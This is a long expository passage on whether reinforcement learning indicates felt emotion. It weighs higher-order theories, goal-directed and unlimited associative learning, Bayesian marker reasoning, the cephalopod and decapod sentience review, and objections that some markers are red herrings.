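Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. In 2017, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown applied this idea to emotion, arguing that fear requires a representation of oneself. According to *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary that disagrees with them, they say other animals have a "defensive survival circuit" instead of fear. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* explains that, on theories of this type, people and animals share subcortical circuits for threat and reward, but activity in those circuits is not enough for an emotional experience. On such theories, a rat that works to receive electrical current in its hypothalamus would show only that one of these circuits is active.

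LeDoux later distinguished levels of awareness. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* reports an example from his 2021 proposal, in which a person recognises a snake and knows that it is dangerous, but feels fear only when the thought also includes "me", as in "this snake could hurt me". Other animals might therefore be aware of danger in some simpler way without feeling fear.

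LeDoux also relies on experiments with masked stimuli, and *The hatching of consciousness* reports that he treats verbal report as the standard for checking every other sign. That standard is reasonable for studying people, but when applied to other species it tends to favour theories on which feeling needs abilities closely related to speech. The commentary adds that, on the rival view, emotional experience gets its tone and valence before human cognitive networks appraise it. LeDoux also says that the higher-order state is not itself conscious, and *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* (2026), a review of his book of that name, asks why representing a state again should produce experience and not just more cognition.

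Rolls combines a higher-order theory with his definition of emotion by reinforcers. *Animal emotion* describes the definition as prescriptive, meaning that it sets out how researchers should use the word "emotion" and what they should measure. The definition does not directly cover feeling, which Rolls thinks requires what he calls higher-order syntactic thoughts.

Rolls starts from plans with several steps. Suppose someone reasons that if A does X, then B will probably do Y, and then C will be able to do Z, and the plan fails. A reward or punishment at the end doesn't show which step was at fault, and trying random changes could take a very long time. But someone who can think about the plan may guess that B never did Y, and replace that step. Rolls proposes that thoughts about thoughts evolved to solve this problem, and that it feels like something to have them. On his view, pleasures and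 pains become felt because the planning system has to take them into account.

The usefulness of correcting plans is good evidence that such a system would evolve, but not that it would feel. On that question, Rolls says only that it is implausible that a system thinking about its own thoughts would feel nothing. In 2025, he added that the human orbitofrontal cortex connects to language areas, and that damage to this cortex impairs people's experience of emotion. The connection might explain how people come to have feelings, or only how they come to talk about them. He calls the proposal a hypothesis and warns against drawing practical conclusions from it.

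Rolls thus avoids the liberalism objection by separating emotion from feeling, which is a major concession. He writes that much reward-guided animal behaviour "need not imply qualia", or felt qualities. By his definition, the rat pressing the lever may have an emotion and feel nothing. He allows that animals close to humans may have feelings if they can manipulate symbols and reflect on doing so.

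A short program fails his test. He excludes supervisory programs that correct other programs by fixed rules, and he requires symbols to be grounded, meaning that they refer to things in the world. In animals, he thinks, the rewards and punishers that genes specify ground the symbols, so reinforcement helps make feeling possible but isn't enough for it. But he says that a computer which really corrected its own one-off plans, using grounded symbols, would on the face of it be conscious. Language models can now write multi-step plans and revise those that fail, so whether they would count as conscious on his view depends largely on whether their symbols are grounded.

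The table compares the theories. An asterisk means that the verdict is an inference from the rule.

| Theory | Intact rat | Severed spinal cord | Nematode or sea slug | Plant or single cell | Ordinary program that learns from reward | Program written to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merker | Feels | No* | Probably not* | No* | No* | Could qualify* |
| Klein and Barron | Feels | No* | Nematode no, sea slug unclear* | Plant unlikely, cell no* | Probably not | Open until someone specifies π |
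| Feinberg and Mallatt | Feels | No | Nematode no, sea slug probably not | No | No* | Unclear, since the criteria are for animals* |
| Integrated information theory | Feels* | Perhaps slightly* | Perhaps slightly* | Perhaps slightly* | Almost nothing on a standard chip | Depends on the hardware |
| Global workspace | Depends on the version; for Carruthers, no fact of the matter | No* | Probably not* | No* | No* | Could qualify* |
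| LeDoux and Brown | No emotion, though perhaps simpler awareness | No* | No emotion* | No* | No* | Unclear* |
| Rolls | Probably not | No* | No* | No* | No* | Yes, if it corrects its own plans and its symbols are grounded |

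## The view that feeling requires a richer kind of learning

Feinberg and Mallatt count learning as a sign of feeling only if it produces complex new behaviour. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine connect feeling with actions that an animal performs to get a particular outcome. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, connect it with learning that has no practical limit. On the last two proposals, a consequence can strengthen a response without feeling like anything.

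### Working for a goal

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food. Alternatively, the food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, as Thorndike's law implies, so that the rat presses without expecting anything. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until the food loses its value.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Dickinson used this fact to tell the two apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. After the rats ate one of the foods, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats made ill after the earned food pressed less than rats made ill after the free food. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

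The experimenters withheld the food in the last stage because a rat that received it could have learned then that pressing brings something nasty. Since no food came, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The comparison with the free food rules out the explanation that nausea had merely made the rats less willing to press levers.

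Rats that press a lever out of habit often keep pressing as much as before when the food has been paired with illness, while rats whose pressing is goal-directed press less. Food reinforced the pressing in both cases, so reinforcement alone can't show which kind of control is at work. If only goal-directed action is a sign of feeling, then Olds's rats need a further test, because they could have run the maze for electrical brain stimulation out of habit alone. An experimenter might pair the stimulation with illness outside the maze and see whether the rats then ran more slowly.

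### Why the rat has to taste the food again

Adams and Dickinson's rats had tasted the food several times while developing an aversion to it. In later experiments, Dickinson and Balleine made rats ill only once, and the rats then pressed the lever as much as before. They pressed less only if they had tasted the food again before the test. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. Similarly, someone who is seasick after eating prawns may order them again the next week and find at the first mouthful that they now taste disgusting.

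Some behaviour can change without this second taste. The online essay *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* compares incentive learning with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, in which a stick popped out whenever rats were about to get a spray of very salty water. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. Almost at once, the rats rushed to the stick and gnawed it, although they had not tasted the salt since their need for it arose. The stick was a Pavlovian cue, since the rats had done nothing to produce the salt. So a bodily need can directly change how an animal reacts to a cue, while actions performed to get an outcome seem to depend on experience of that outcome.

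Dickinson and Balleine explain the difference by supposing that the rat has two systems. One produces basic motivation, such as hunger and nausea. The other stores what each action leads to and how good that result is. The second system has no direct access to the first, so it learns what a food is worth only when the rat eats it and reacts to it. Dickinson and Balleine propose that hedonic experience, meaning felt pleasure or displeasure, connects the two.

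The experiments are good evidence that tasting the food passes some information from one system to the other. They are much weaker evidence that the animal feels this information, since a thermostat also gets information about a room's temperature only through its sensor. Dickinson and Balleine can reply that in people, disgust is plainly what changes the value of prawns. But the same underlying process may cause people both to notice the disgust and to revise the value, in which case the feeling would accompany the revision without causing it.

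*Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (Wassum, Ostlund, Balleine and others, 2009) complicates the connection with an experiment that made a reward better instead of worse. Rats that had gone two hours without food learned to press one lever to get access to a second, which delivered sugar water. The experimenters later let them drink the sugar water after either 2 or 23 hours without food, and the next day tested them on the levers with no sugar water. Rats that had drunk it after 23 hours licked faster, a common measure of how much a rat likes a taste, and pressed more the next day.

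The experimenters injected naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into one of three brain regions in some rats before they drank. When they injected it into the nucleus accumbens shell or the ventral pallidum, hunger no longer made the rats lick faster, but the rats still pressed more the next day. When they injected it into the basolateral amygdala, the rats licked faster but did not press more. Naloxone therefore blocked either the sign of liking or the new value, but not both, depending on where it was injected.

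If rats learn what sugar water is worth by enjoying it, blocking the extra enjoyment should have prevented the extra pressing. Dickinson and Balleine could say that licking measures a reaction of the mouth, and that the feeling that sets the value depends on the amygdala. If so, a standard measure of liking doesn't measure the relevant feeling. The evidence is also modest. The groups had between 16 and 26 rats, and in the first two regions the data favored hunger having no effect on licking under naloxone over it having one by only two or three to one.

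In a further test, giving the rats naloxone in the amygdala just before they returned to the levers made no difference. A rat apparently doesn't need to repeat the process to use a value it has already stored, much as a person can avoid prawns without feeling sick at the thought of them. If so, goal-directed pressing is evidence at most that the rat felt something when it learned the value, not that it feels anything as it presses.

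### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrow their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of features, including a boundary, a metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for something to be alive. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one ability that requires all of these features, and chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to pass on a practically endless range of variations.

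Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the same method to consciousness. They give a list of eight capacities that they think most theorists would accept as jointly enough for experience in a living organism:

- sharing information widely across the brain
- perceiving whole objects and telling them apart
- selective attention
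- representing the world and one's own body
- combining information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting through a body
- telling the effects of one's own movements from other events

They then look for a kind of learning that needs all eight, and propose unlimited associative learning, or UAL. It has five components, which a bird learning about berries could illustrate:

1. *Compound stimuli.* The bird learns about a combination of features, such as berries that are both red and smooth, and treats them differently from red, hairy ones.
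2. *Novelty.* The combination can be one that the bird has never met and has no inborn reaction to. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, an earlier statement of the theory, makes the range of actions that the animal can learn practically limitless too.
3. *Second-order conditioning.* After learning that the berries are good, the bird learns that a certain silvery leaf predicts the berries, and the leaf becomes attractive as well. Such links can form long chains.
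4. *Trace conditioning.* The bird can connect a sound with a hawk that appears only after the sound has stopped.
5. *Revaluation.* If the berries go bad, the bird quickly stops seeking them.

Thirty features that can each be present or absent make more than a billion combinations. No animal could have a ready-made connection for each, so an animal must be able to build representations as it needs them. Birch and colleagues argue that this requires the eight capacities. For example, a bird can't learn about smooth red berries without binding smoothness and redness into one object, and it can't link a sound to a later event without keeping the sound in memory.

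Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates have unlimited associative learning (UAL), along with some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, and the octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. But Birch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested all the components of UAL together in one animal. Researchers had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. In bees and flies, the evidence on compound stimuli came mostly from experiments on vision and the evidence on second-order conditioning from experiments on smell, so two simpler mechanisms might explain the results.

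### Verdicts on the simplest learners

Neither proposal gives any reason to think that a severed spinal cord feels anything. Grau's group distinguished instrumental learning from the more complex operant learning, and holding up a leg to avoid a shock is the simpler kind, a modified reflex. To pass the devaluation test, the cord would have to represent the shock as the result of the leg's position and change its response when the shock's value changed. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, the most recent statement of their theory, compare the knee-jerk reflex in people with and without an intact cord. A person feels the jerk if its signals reach an active brain capable of UAL, but the reflex doesn't need the feeling and still occurs when injury has cut the cord off from the brain.

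Ginsburg and Jablonka tentatively conjecture that learning in nematodes and sea slugs is too limited to count as UAL. Birch and colleagues mention that pond snails, which are molluscs like sea slugs, can do second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and say that future experiments could easily refute the claim that such animals lack UAL. Under Dickinson and Balleine's proposal, a worm or slug would have to change a learned action because its outcome had lost value, without further practice at the action.

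However, Birch and colleagues call UAL a positive marker, meaning that it can show that an animal is conscious, but failing the test isn't evidence that the animal feels nothing. Mallatt urged them to rule out consciousness in animals without integrated maps of their bodies and surroundings. In *The learning‑consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) declined, partly because a more modest claim is easier for rival theorists to accept.

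This caution limits UAL as a response to the liberalism objection, because UAL gives a reason to think that the rat feels but no reason to think that the cord does not. Someone who says that whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to it can accept the whole UAL theory and still believe that the cord feels its shocks. To deny that the cord feels them, a defender of UAL needs a separate argument that feeling requires at least some of the eight capacities.

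The theory also leaves open which reinforcers an animal feels. People are capable of unlimited associative learning (UAL), yet the former addicts pressed for morphine that they said they couldn't feel. Dickinson and Balleine can explain this case better, because the participants may have been pressing from habit. Devaluing the drug would test whether they were.

### Whether rich learning depends on awareness

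People can report what they noticed, so experiments on people can test whether the abilities that make up unlimited associative learning (UAL) depend on awareness. Birch and colleagues (2020) predict that someone who is unaware of a stimulus may still learn about it in simple ways, but not in the ways that make up UAL. They predict the same for pictures shown in the blind part of a blindsighted person's visual field.

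Research on trace conditioning partly supports the prediction. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and, after a pause, felt a puff of air in the eye. Only those who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in anticipation, and a distracting film interfered with the learning. In a follow-up, people who had to predict the puff learned to blink after the tone, but people who had to predict their own blinks did not. Gottlieb (2024) argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* that these results show the importance of attention. Attention and awareness usually go together, but some evidence suggests that people with blindsight can attend to things they do not consciously see.

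Birch and colleagues (2021) also cite studies of other kinds of learning. In one, by Lina Skora and others, people seemed to need awareness of visual cues even for simple instrumental conditioning. In another, by Eoin Travers and others, people needed awareness to learn quickly that a cue's relevance had changed. Birch and colleagues count these results as support but call the evidence inconclusive. Skora's result is a difficulty for a theory that distinguishes rich learning from simple learning, because if people need awareness for both, the richness of the learning doesn't determine whether they need it.

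On the other side, Anat Arzi and others reported in 2012 that sleeping people could learn by trace conditioning. A defender could reply that people may have experiences while asleep and forget them. Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2020) says that a surprising amount of learning can occur without conscious perception, such as learning to fear stimuli one has not consciously seen. This is consistent with the theory as long as the learning is simple. Birch and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that anyone can perform the whole UAL package unconsciously.

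Most of these studies, like the experiments with masked faces, examine awareness of a cue or of its connection with what follows, not whether the consequence feels good or bad. Even if a person must see a picture to learn which response earns money, it does not follow that the money must feel good. A more direct test would make the reward itself undetectable, devalue it, and then check whether the person's choices changed.

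### Why open-ended learning should be felt

Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument depends on the list of eight capacities. They say that a living thing capable of UAL must have these capacities, and that having them is enough for experience. Unlike Dickinson and Balleine, they don't identify the feeling with a particular signal in learning.

In a commentary on the 2020 paper, Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers object that all eight capacities may accompany consciousness in people without explaining it. They add that theorists who accept the list for people may still disagree about how simple each capacity can become before the list is no longer enough for consciousness. A bee's attention, for instance, may be much simpler than a person's.

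Birch and colleagues reply that human consciousness can plainly do without abilities such as language, inner speech and mental imagery, and that removing everything it can do without leaves some version of the system that UAL requires. They point out that people who lost language to aphasia and later recovered recall having had experiences in the meantime, and that some people have no mental imagery. They admit that the evidence is weaker for other abilities, such as understanding other people's minds. The evidence also shows only that people can lack one ability at a time and still be conscious, so a person who lacked all of them at once might not be.

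Higher-order theorists reject Birch and colleagues' list. LeDoux and Brown, writing with David Rosenthal, say that it leaves out something essential, a representation of one's own mental states. Birch and colleagues (2021) ask what happens when someone sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If the experience is blue, the thought seems to contribute nothing to what the experience is like. If the experience is red, thoughts determine what people experience, yet people can see many more shades than they have concepts for. This is a problem for some higher-order theories, but even if Birch and colleagues are right about it, that does not show that their own list is enough.

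Birch has argued elsewhere that researchers can use abilities such as trace conditioning as evidence of consciousness, much as symptoms are evidence of a disease, without first choosing a theory. Gottlieb replies that the reasons for connecting trace conditioning with consciousness mainly support a connection with global access, so trace conditioning is clear evidence of consciousness only under the few theories that give global access the right role. If he is right, a marker that seems neutral depends on a theory. Its defenders can answer with more experiments on people, though those rely on reports, which animals can't give.

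### Feeling without rich learning

An animal might feel pain even though it can learn only in simple ways. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) accept newborn babies as an example. They think babies feel hunger before their behaviour shows unlimited associative learning (UAL), because UAL needs memories that take time to accumulate. In their view, babies are conscious because they are born with brains that evolved through selection for UAL, and the activity of such a brain is enough for consciousness.

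Damage to the hippocampus also impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, yet people with such damage can still say when something hurts. Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory doesn't imply that they would stop feeling pain, but it does predict that damage to one component of UAL will impair the others to some extent. The naloxone experiment suggests that feeling can also change without learning in rats, at least for a short time. When the opioid receptors in their amygdala were blocked, the rats failed to learn the sugar water's new value but still licked as if they liked it more.

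Nobody in this dispute claims that a creature feels only while it is learning richly, but these cases still make it harder to use rich learning to rule out feeling in other species. If a baby can feel before it can show UAL, then a slug's failure to show UAL doesn't settle whether it feels. Defenders would say that the baby belongs to a species whose brain is built for UAL, while the slug probably doesn't. To judge the slug this way, researchers would have to look at its brain as well as its learning.

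The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that the theory overstates the importance of learning. An active animal has to tell what it is causing from what is happening to it, moment by moment, whether or not it remembers anything. Birch and colleagues (2021) allow that he may be right about which ability mattered more in evolution, but add that once a species has the capacities behind UAL, it can use them for other purposes. A wounded animal that dies without learning anything from the wound could therefore have suffered.

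### Programs that pass

A short program can pass the devaluation test. Suppose that it stores the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) that each action *a* leads to each outcome *o*, and separately stores how good each outcome is, *u*(*o*). It chooses the action with the highest value:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Let pressing a lever bring food nine times in ten, and let food be worth 10. Let pulling a chain bring water eight times in ten, and let water be worth 5. Getting nothing is worth 0. Pressing is then worth 9 and pulling is worth 4, so the program presses. If the programmer changes the value of food to −5, pressing is worth −4.5, and the program switches to the chain at once.

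A program that works by habit stores only one number for each action, *Q*(*a*), and after each reward *r* moves it part of the way towards *r*:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*(*a*))

Suppose *Q* is 9 for pressing and 4 for pulling. Devaluing the food doesn't affect either number. If the food stops coming, the second program presses eight more times before the stored value of pressing falls below 4 and it pulls the chain. Both programs learn from reward, but only the first behaves like Adams and Dickinson's rats. The first program would also reproduce incentive learning if a few more lines of code gave it a variable for nausea and let it revise *u*(food) only when it next receives food.

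Dickinson and Balleine could say that this variable is not real nausea, so the program has no basic motivation to connect with its goals. That seems right, but then the devaluation test indicates feeling only in creatures that already have states such as hunger and nausea, and it can't show which creatures have them.

Birch and colleagues (2020) consider a similar objection to UAL. They allow that an artificial system might achieve open-ended learning with few or none of the eight capacities. They compare such a system to a computer virus, which has a kind of unlimited heredity without being alive but could not exist if living things had not evolved first. Likewise, they say, artificial UAL would exist only because conscious designers had made it, so it would not undermine UAL as a marker of when consciousness evolved.

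This is a good reply for a theory about evolution, but it doesn't help someone who wants to define felt valence by learning, because it grants that a program could learn as richly as a rat and feel nothing. Birch and colleagues claim only that the eight capacities are enough for experience in living organisms. Researchers could often look for those capacities directly in a program's design, without relying on learning as a clue. If they found all eight, they would still have to decide whether the restriction to living organisms reflects something that feeling requires, or only the fact that every uncontroversial example so far has been alive.

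## The view that reinforcement is evidence of feeling, not its definition

A program that learns from reward and feels nothing would refute the claim that feeling consists in such learning, but not the claim that such learning is evidence of feeling. Wet pavement is good evidence of rain, even though a burst pipe can also wet the pavement. Someone who treats reinforcement as evidence can therefore accept that a severed spinal cord learns from shocks without feeling them, and still count a rat's learning as one reason to think the rat feels.

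Researchers use the term "marker" for an observation that raises the probability of feeling without proving or defining it. On this approach, no single behaviour settles whether an animal feels, but several markers together can make a strong case. The spinal cord example still matters, because passing a test is weaker evidence of feeling when unfeeling things often pass it too.

### How much a marker adds

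Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the effect of a marker on the probability of feeling. If *F* means that an animal feels and *L* that it shows simple reinforcement learning, then

*P*(*F* | *L*) = *P*(*L* | *F*) *P*(*F*) / [*P*(*L* | *F*) *P*(*F*) + *P*(*L* | not *F*) *P*(not *F*)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unfamiliar animal has a 0.10 chance of feeling before anyone tests whether it learns, and that the chance of finding simple reinforcement learning is 0.95 if it feels and 0.60 if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such animals, 100 would feel, and 95 of those would learn. Of the 900 that did not feel, 540 would learn. The probability that a learner feels is therefore 95 out of 635, or about 0.15.

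The result depends heavily on how common learning is without feeling:

| Chance of learning if the animal does not feel | Probability that a learner feels |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |

Estimating the figure in the first column requires knowing which learners feel nothing. Learning in spinal cords, worms and programs raises the estimate only for people who already think these learners feel nothing.

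Failing the test would be more informative. Of the 365 animals that did not learn, only 5 would feel, so the probability that an animal feels would fall from 0.10 to about 0.014.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who gives a rat a 0.90 chance of feeling, because its brain resembles a human brain, would raise this only to about 0.93 after finding that it learns from reinforcement. On these numbers, most of the case for feeling in rats comes from the similarity of their brains to human brains.

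Weak markers can add up. If an animal showed eight independent markers, each as weak as this one, the probability that it feels would rise from 0.10 to about 0.81. Independent here means that among animals that feel, showing one marker makes the others no more likely, and that the same holds among animals that don't. If all eight came from a single process, so that an animal with one always had the rest, they would raise the probability only to 0.15, the same as one marker would.

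### Eight criteria for sentience

In 2020 the UK government asked Jonathan Birch, who also worked on unlimited associative learning, and several other researchers whether cephalopods (such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps) can feel. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 scientific studies. It revised a list of criteria from 1991 that had been designed mainly for vertebrates, and gave each group of animals a confidence level for each criterion. The table gives the ratings for three of the groups. Penaeid shrimps are a family that people farm for food.

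| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, which detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways connecting the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Responses to harm that painkillers, similar drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals alter as they would if it felt pain | High | Very high | Medium |
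| 5. Motivational trade-offs between harm and reward | Medium | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. Associative learning about harm | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured, for example by learning to take them | High | Very low | Very low |

"Very high" means the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the animals meet the criterion. "High" means the evidence convinced the authors but left some doubt. "Medium" means they had concerns about its reliability. "Low" means there was little evidence either way, so it doesn't imply that the animals probably fail the criterion.

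For each group of animals, the authors then counted the criteria they had high or very high confidence it met. They treated seven or eight as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. If a group met one or none, they considered its sentience unknown or unlikely. Octopuses met seven criteria, true crabs five and penaeid shrimps one. The shrimps' score largely reflects a lack of research, and the authors were not highly confident that any group failed any criterion. They recommended that animal welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods, pointing out that laws protecting vertebrates already generalise from a few well-studied species such as laboratory rats.

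Birch and colleagues considered some criteria more important than others. They thought that an animal without feelings could easily have nociceptors, whereas valuing painkillers when injured was compelling evidence of feeling by itself. They didn't assign numerical weights because these would have been partly arbitrary.

Reinforcement appears in the seventh criterion, which an animal meets by associating a harmful stimulus with a neutral one or by learning new ways to avoid harm through reinforcement. Becoming more or less responsive to a repeated stimulus isn't enough, since even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, can become more responsive. The authors acknowledged that people seem to learn simple associations unconsciously. They thought some kinds of learning, including instrumental learning and learning across a gap in time, had stronger links with sentience, but treated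 all associative learning as relevant because this was still under debate.

A severed spinal cord is a useful test of the scoring. The lower cord still receives signals from nociceptors in the legs. It learns to avoid shocks, and Mason and Lavery report that morphine reduces reflexes in rats with severed cords. On a generous reading the cord meets three criteria, which in an animal would amount to substantial evidence of sentience. Birch and colleagues could reply that they wrote the criteria for whole animals, that they offered the scoring only as a rule of thumb, and that the cord definitely lacks the brain regions that the second and third criteria require. That is a good reply, but the last point depends on counting a definite failure as evidence against sentience. Apart from the lowest grade, their scheme counts only successes, whereas Bayes's rule counts failures too.

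### Birch's theory-light method

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch asks how researchers should choose markers. One method, which he calls theory-heavy, is to develop a theory of consciousness in people and apply it to other animals. He thinks this leads to a dilemma. Human reports are good evidence that a complete, healthy human brain is enough for consciousness, but no other animal has one. A theory that requires less than that will cover more animals, but its evidence has to come from people who cannot report what they experience, such as children born without most of their cortex.

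A theory-neutral method instead collects similarities between people and animals. The philosopher Michael Tye proposes that if an animal responds to a harmful stimulus as people do, and pain causes the response in people, then pain probably causes it in the animal too, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Birch applies this to learned avoidance. People often avoid things because those things have hurt them, but severed spinal cords and nematodes also learn to avoid things, and he says it would be "credulous" to infer without further argument that they feel. Tye could answer that the cord's lack of a brain is a reason to think otherwise. But insects also lack most of the structures in a human brain, and deciding which differences matter requires some theory of what feeling needs.

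Birch proposes a theory-light method, which assumes only that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes a cluster of abilities easier to exercise on it. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis. Candidates for the cluster include adapting quickly when the relation between a cue and what follows it reverses, connecting information from different senses, and the kind of trace conditioning that Clark and Squire studied, in which people learn the interval between a tone and a puff of air.

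Researchers would look for the same cluster of abilities in an animal, then test it using masking and other methods that make people perceive things unconsciously. A bee can't say whether it saw a masked picture, but if such a method removed every ability in the cluster and left simpler learning intact, that would be evidence both that the method prevented conscious perception and that the abilities normally involve it.

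When Birch wrote, experimenters had shown that honeybees can learn that an odour predicts sugar about five seconds later, but not that they learn the length of the interval. Bumblebees that had learned to find food by a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a cross-shaped visual pattern. Nobody had yet tested whether masking removes these abilities.

This method helps answer the liberalism objection because it counts a kind of learning as evidence of feeling only if experiments on people have linked that learning with consciousness. Until they link simple learned avoidance with consciousness, finding it in a severed spinal cord is not evidence that the cord feels anything. The method can also go wrong, because abilities might vary together for a reason other than consciousness. For example, they might all need attention, which may not require awareness.

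The facilitation hypothesis is also about perception, so even a bee that passed every test might get no pleasure from the nectar. The criteria in the 2021 review bear more directly on feeling because they concern harm, but nobody had shown that they vary together in the way Birch wants. By his own standard, this checklist is weaker evidence than a proven cluster, but the government needed advice based on the studies that existed.

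### Red herrings

Mason and Lavery think that many popular markers of feeling should no longer be used. They look at four kinds of subject that they assume feel nothing (abbreviated "S.P.U.D."): plants and protozoa, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, decerebrate mammals and birds, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. If such subjects can make a response, they argue, the response does not require feeling, so it is not evidence that fish feel pain.

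Their list of red herrings includes approaching and withdrawing from things, reactions that look emotional, and changes in those reactions after painkillers or a period without food. It also includes Pavlovian conditioning, even across some gaps in time, and simple instrumental learning. Several of these overlap with the fourth, sixth and seventh criteria in the 2021 review.

The human experiments concern rewards most directly. In one, people gripped a handle harder for a larger sum of money even when its picture appeared too briefly for them to see consciously. In another, people could change the temperature at a spot on one hand and were told to keep it as steady as possible. The temperature changes rewarded or punished them for something else, such as tolerating more heat, and they learned to do this whether or not they could report the reinforcer. These results are good evidence that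 reinforcers people don't notice can influence them. But the grip experiment, like the morphine study, used a task people already knew, so it is weaker evidence that an unfelt reward can teach a new action. Some similar findings have also failed to replicate.

Mason and Lavery also object to long lists of weak markers. They say a response that is as consistent with a lack of awareness as with awareness has little or no value, however many similar responses accompany it. By Bayes's rule, finding a marker that is equally likely with and without feeling leaves the probability of feeling at 0.10, and so does finding eight of them.

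A response that can occur without feeling may still be evidence of feeling if it is less likely without it, just as wet pavement is evidence of rain even though a burst pipe can also cause it. To conclude that Pavlovian conditioning has no value as a marker, Mason and Lavery would need to show that it is about as common in things that don't feel as in things that do. This is quite plausible for the simplest learning, which is so widespread. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed possible signs of feeling in invertebrates, also gives little weight to Pavlovian conditioning, partly because severed spinal cords can do it. It treats learning to perform an unfamiliar action as only slightly better evidence than other operant learning.

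### Whether the four groups feel nothing

The whole argument depends on the assumption that the four kinds of subject feel nothing. Mason and Lavery acknowledge this assumption and give different reasons for it for each group.

Decerebrate animals are the most doubtful case. Mason and Lavery assume that mammals and birds need their cerebrum to feel, but Panksepp places raw feeling below the cortex. A decerebrate animal may still have the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region he connects with intense feelings. Merker's theory supports feeling in these animals less clearly, because they have lost the hypothalamus, part of the system he thinks matters.

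The simplest markers would still fail if decerebrates were left out, because severed spinal cords show simple instrumental learning and sleeping people show Pavlovian conditioning. Leaving decerebrates out would matter more for responses whose only evidence of occurring without feeling comes from decerebrates. For example, decerebrate pigeons can learn to peck according to whether a light signals that food is available. If those pigeons feel something, their behaviour doesn't show that this kind of learning occurs without feeling.

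Mason and Lavery assume that an animal with a brain needs it to feel, and they cite evidence that damage to nerves outside the brain does not impair human consciousness. Neither that evidence nor the reports of people with spinal injuries settle whether a severed spinal cord has feelings of its own, though the case that it does is very weak.

Unlike the other subjects, unaware people belong to a species that feels. Mason and Lavery admit that what a person can do without a feeling at one moment may be a poor guide to what a creature that never feels could do. A sleeping person's brain has developed through years of conscious life, and some of what it does might be impossible for a brain that had never been conscious. Unaware people may also have faint or forgotten experiences, as is possible in the morphine and sleep experiments.

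### More promising measures

Mason and Lavery recommend measures that their four kinds of subject don't seem to pass. They present these measures as candidates for testing and say that no marker is yet conclusive.

The first is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it after a delay. People with blindsight can reach around an unseen obstacle, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. This suggests conscious sight helps keep the information available. Like Birch's cluster, this finding is evidence about perception, not about pleasure or pain.

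The second is operant learning. Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. One would produce a reward too faint to notice, another an equally faint punishment, and the third nothing. If people came to prefer the rewarding one, even fully operant learning would not require a felt reward. If they didn't, that could be because operant learning requires a felt reward, or because the reward was too faint to teach anything.

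For the third, experimenters train animals to report their own states. A rat learns to press one lever when a drug has put it in a certain state and another when it hasn't. Rats trained to report the effects of PTZ, a drug that causes anxiety, pressed the PTZ lever when they encountered a cat. Rats trained to report an alcohol hangover pressed the hangover lever during withdrawal from morphine. These results are good evidence that rats can detect their internal states and group them roughly as people would. But people with blindsight can also answer correctly about things they don't consciously see. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest requiring more than 90 per cent accuracy, penalising wrong answers and letting the animal decline to answer.

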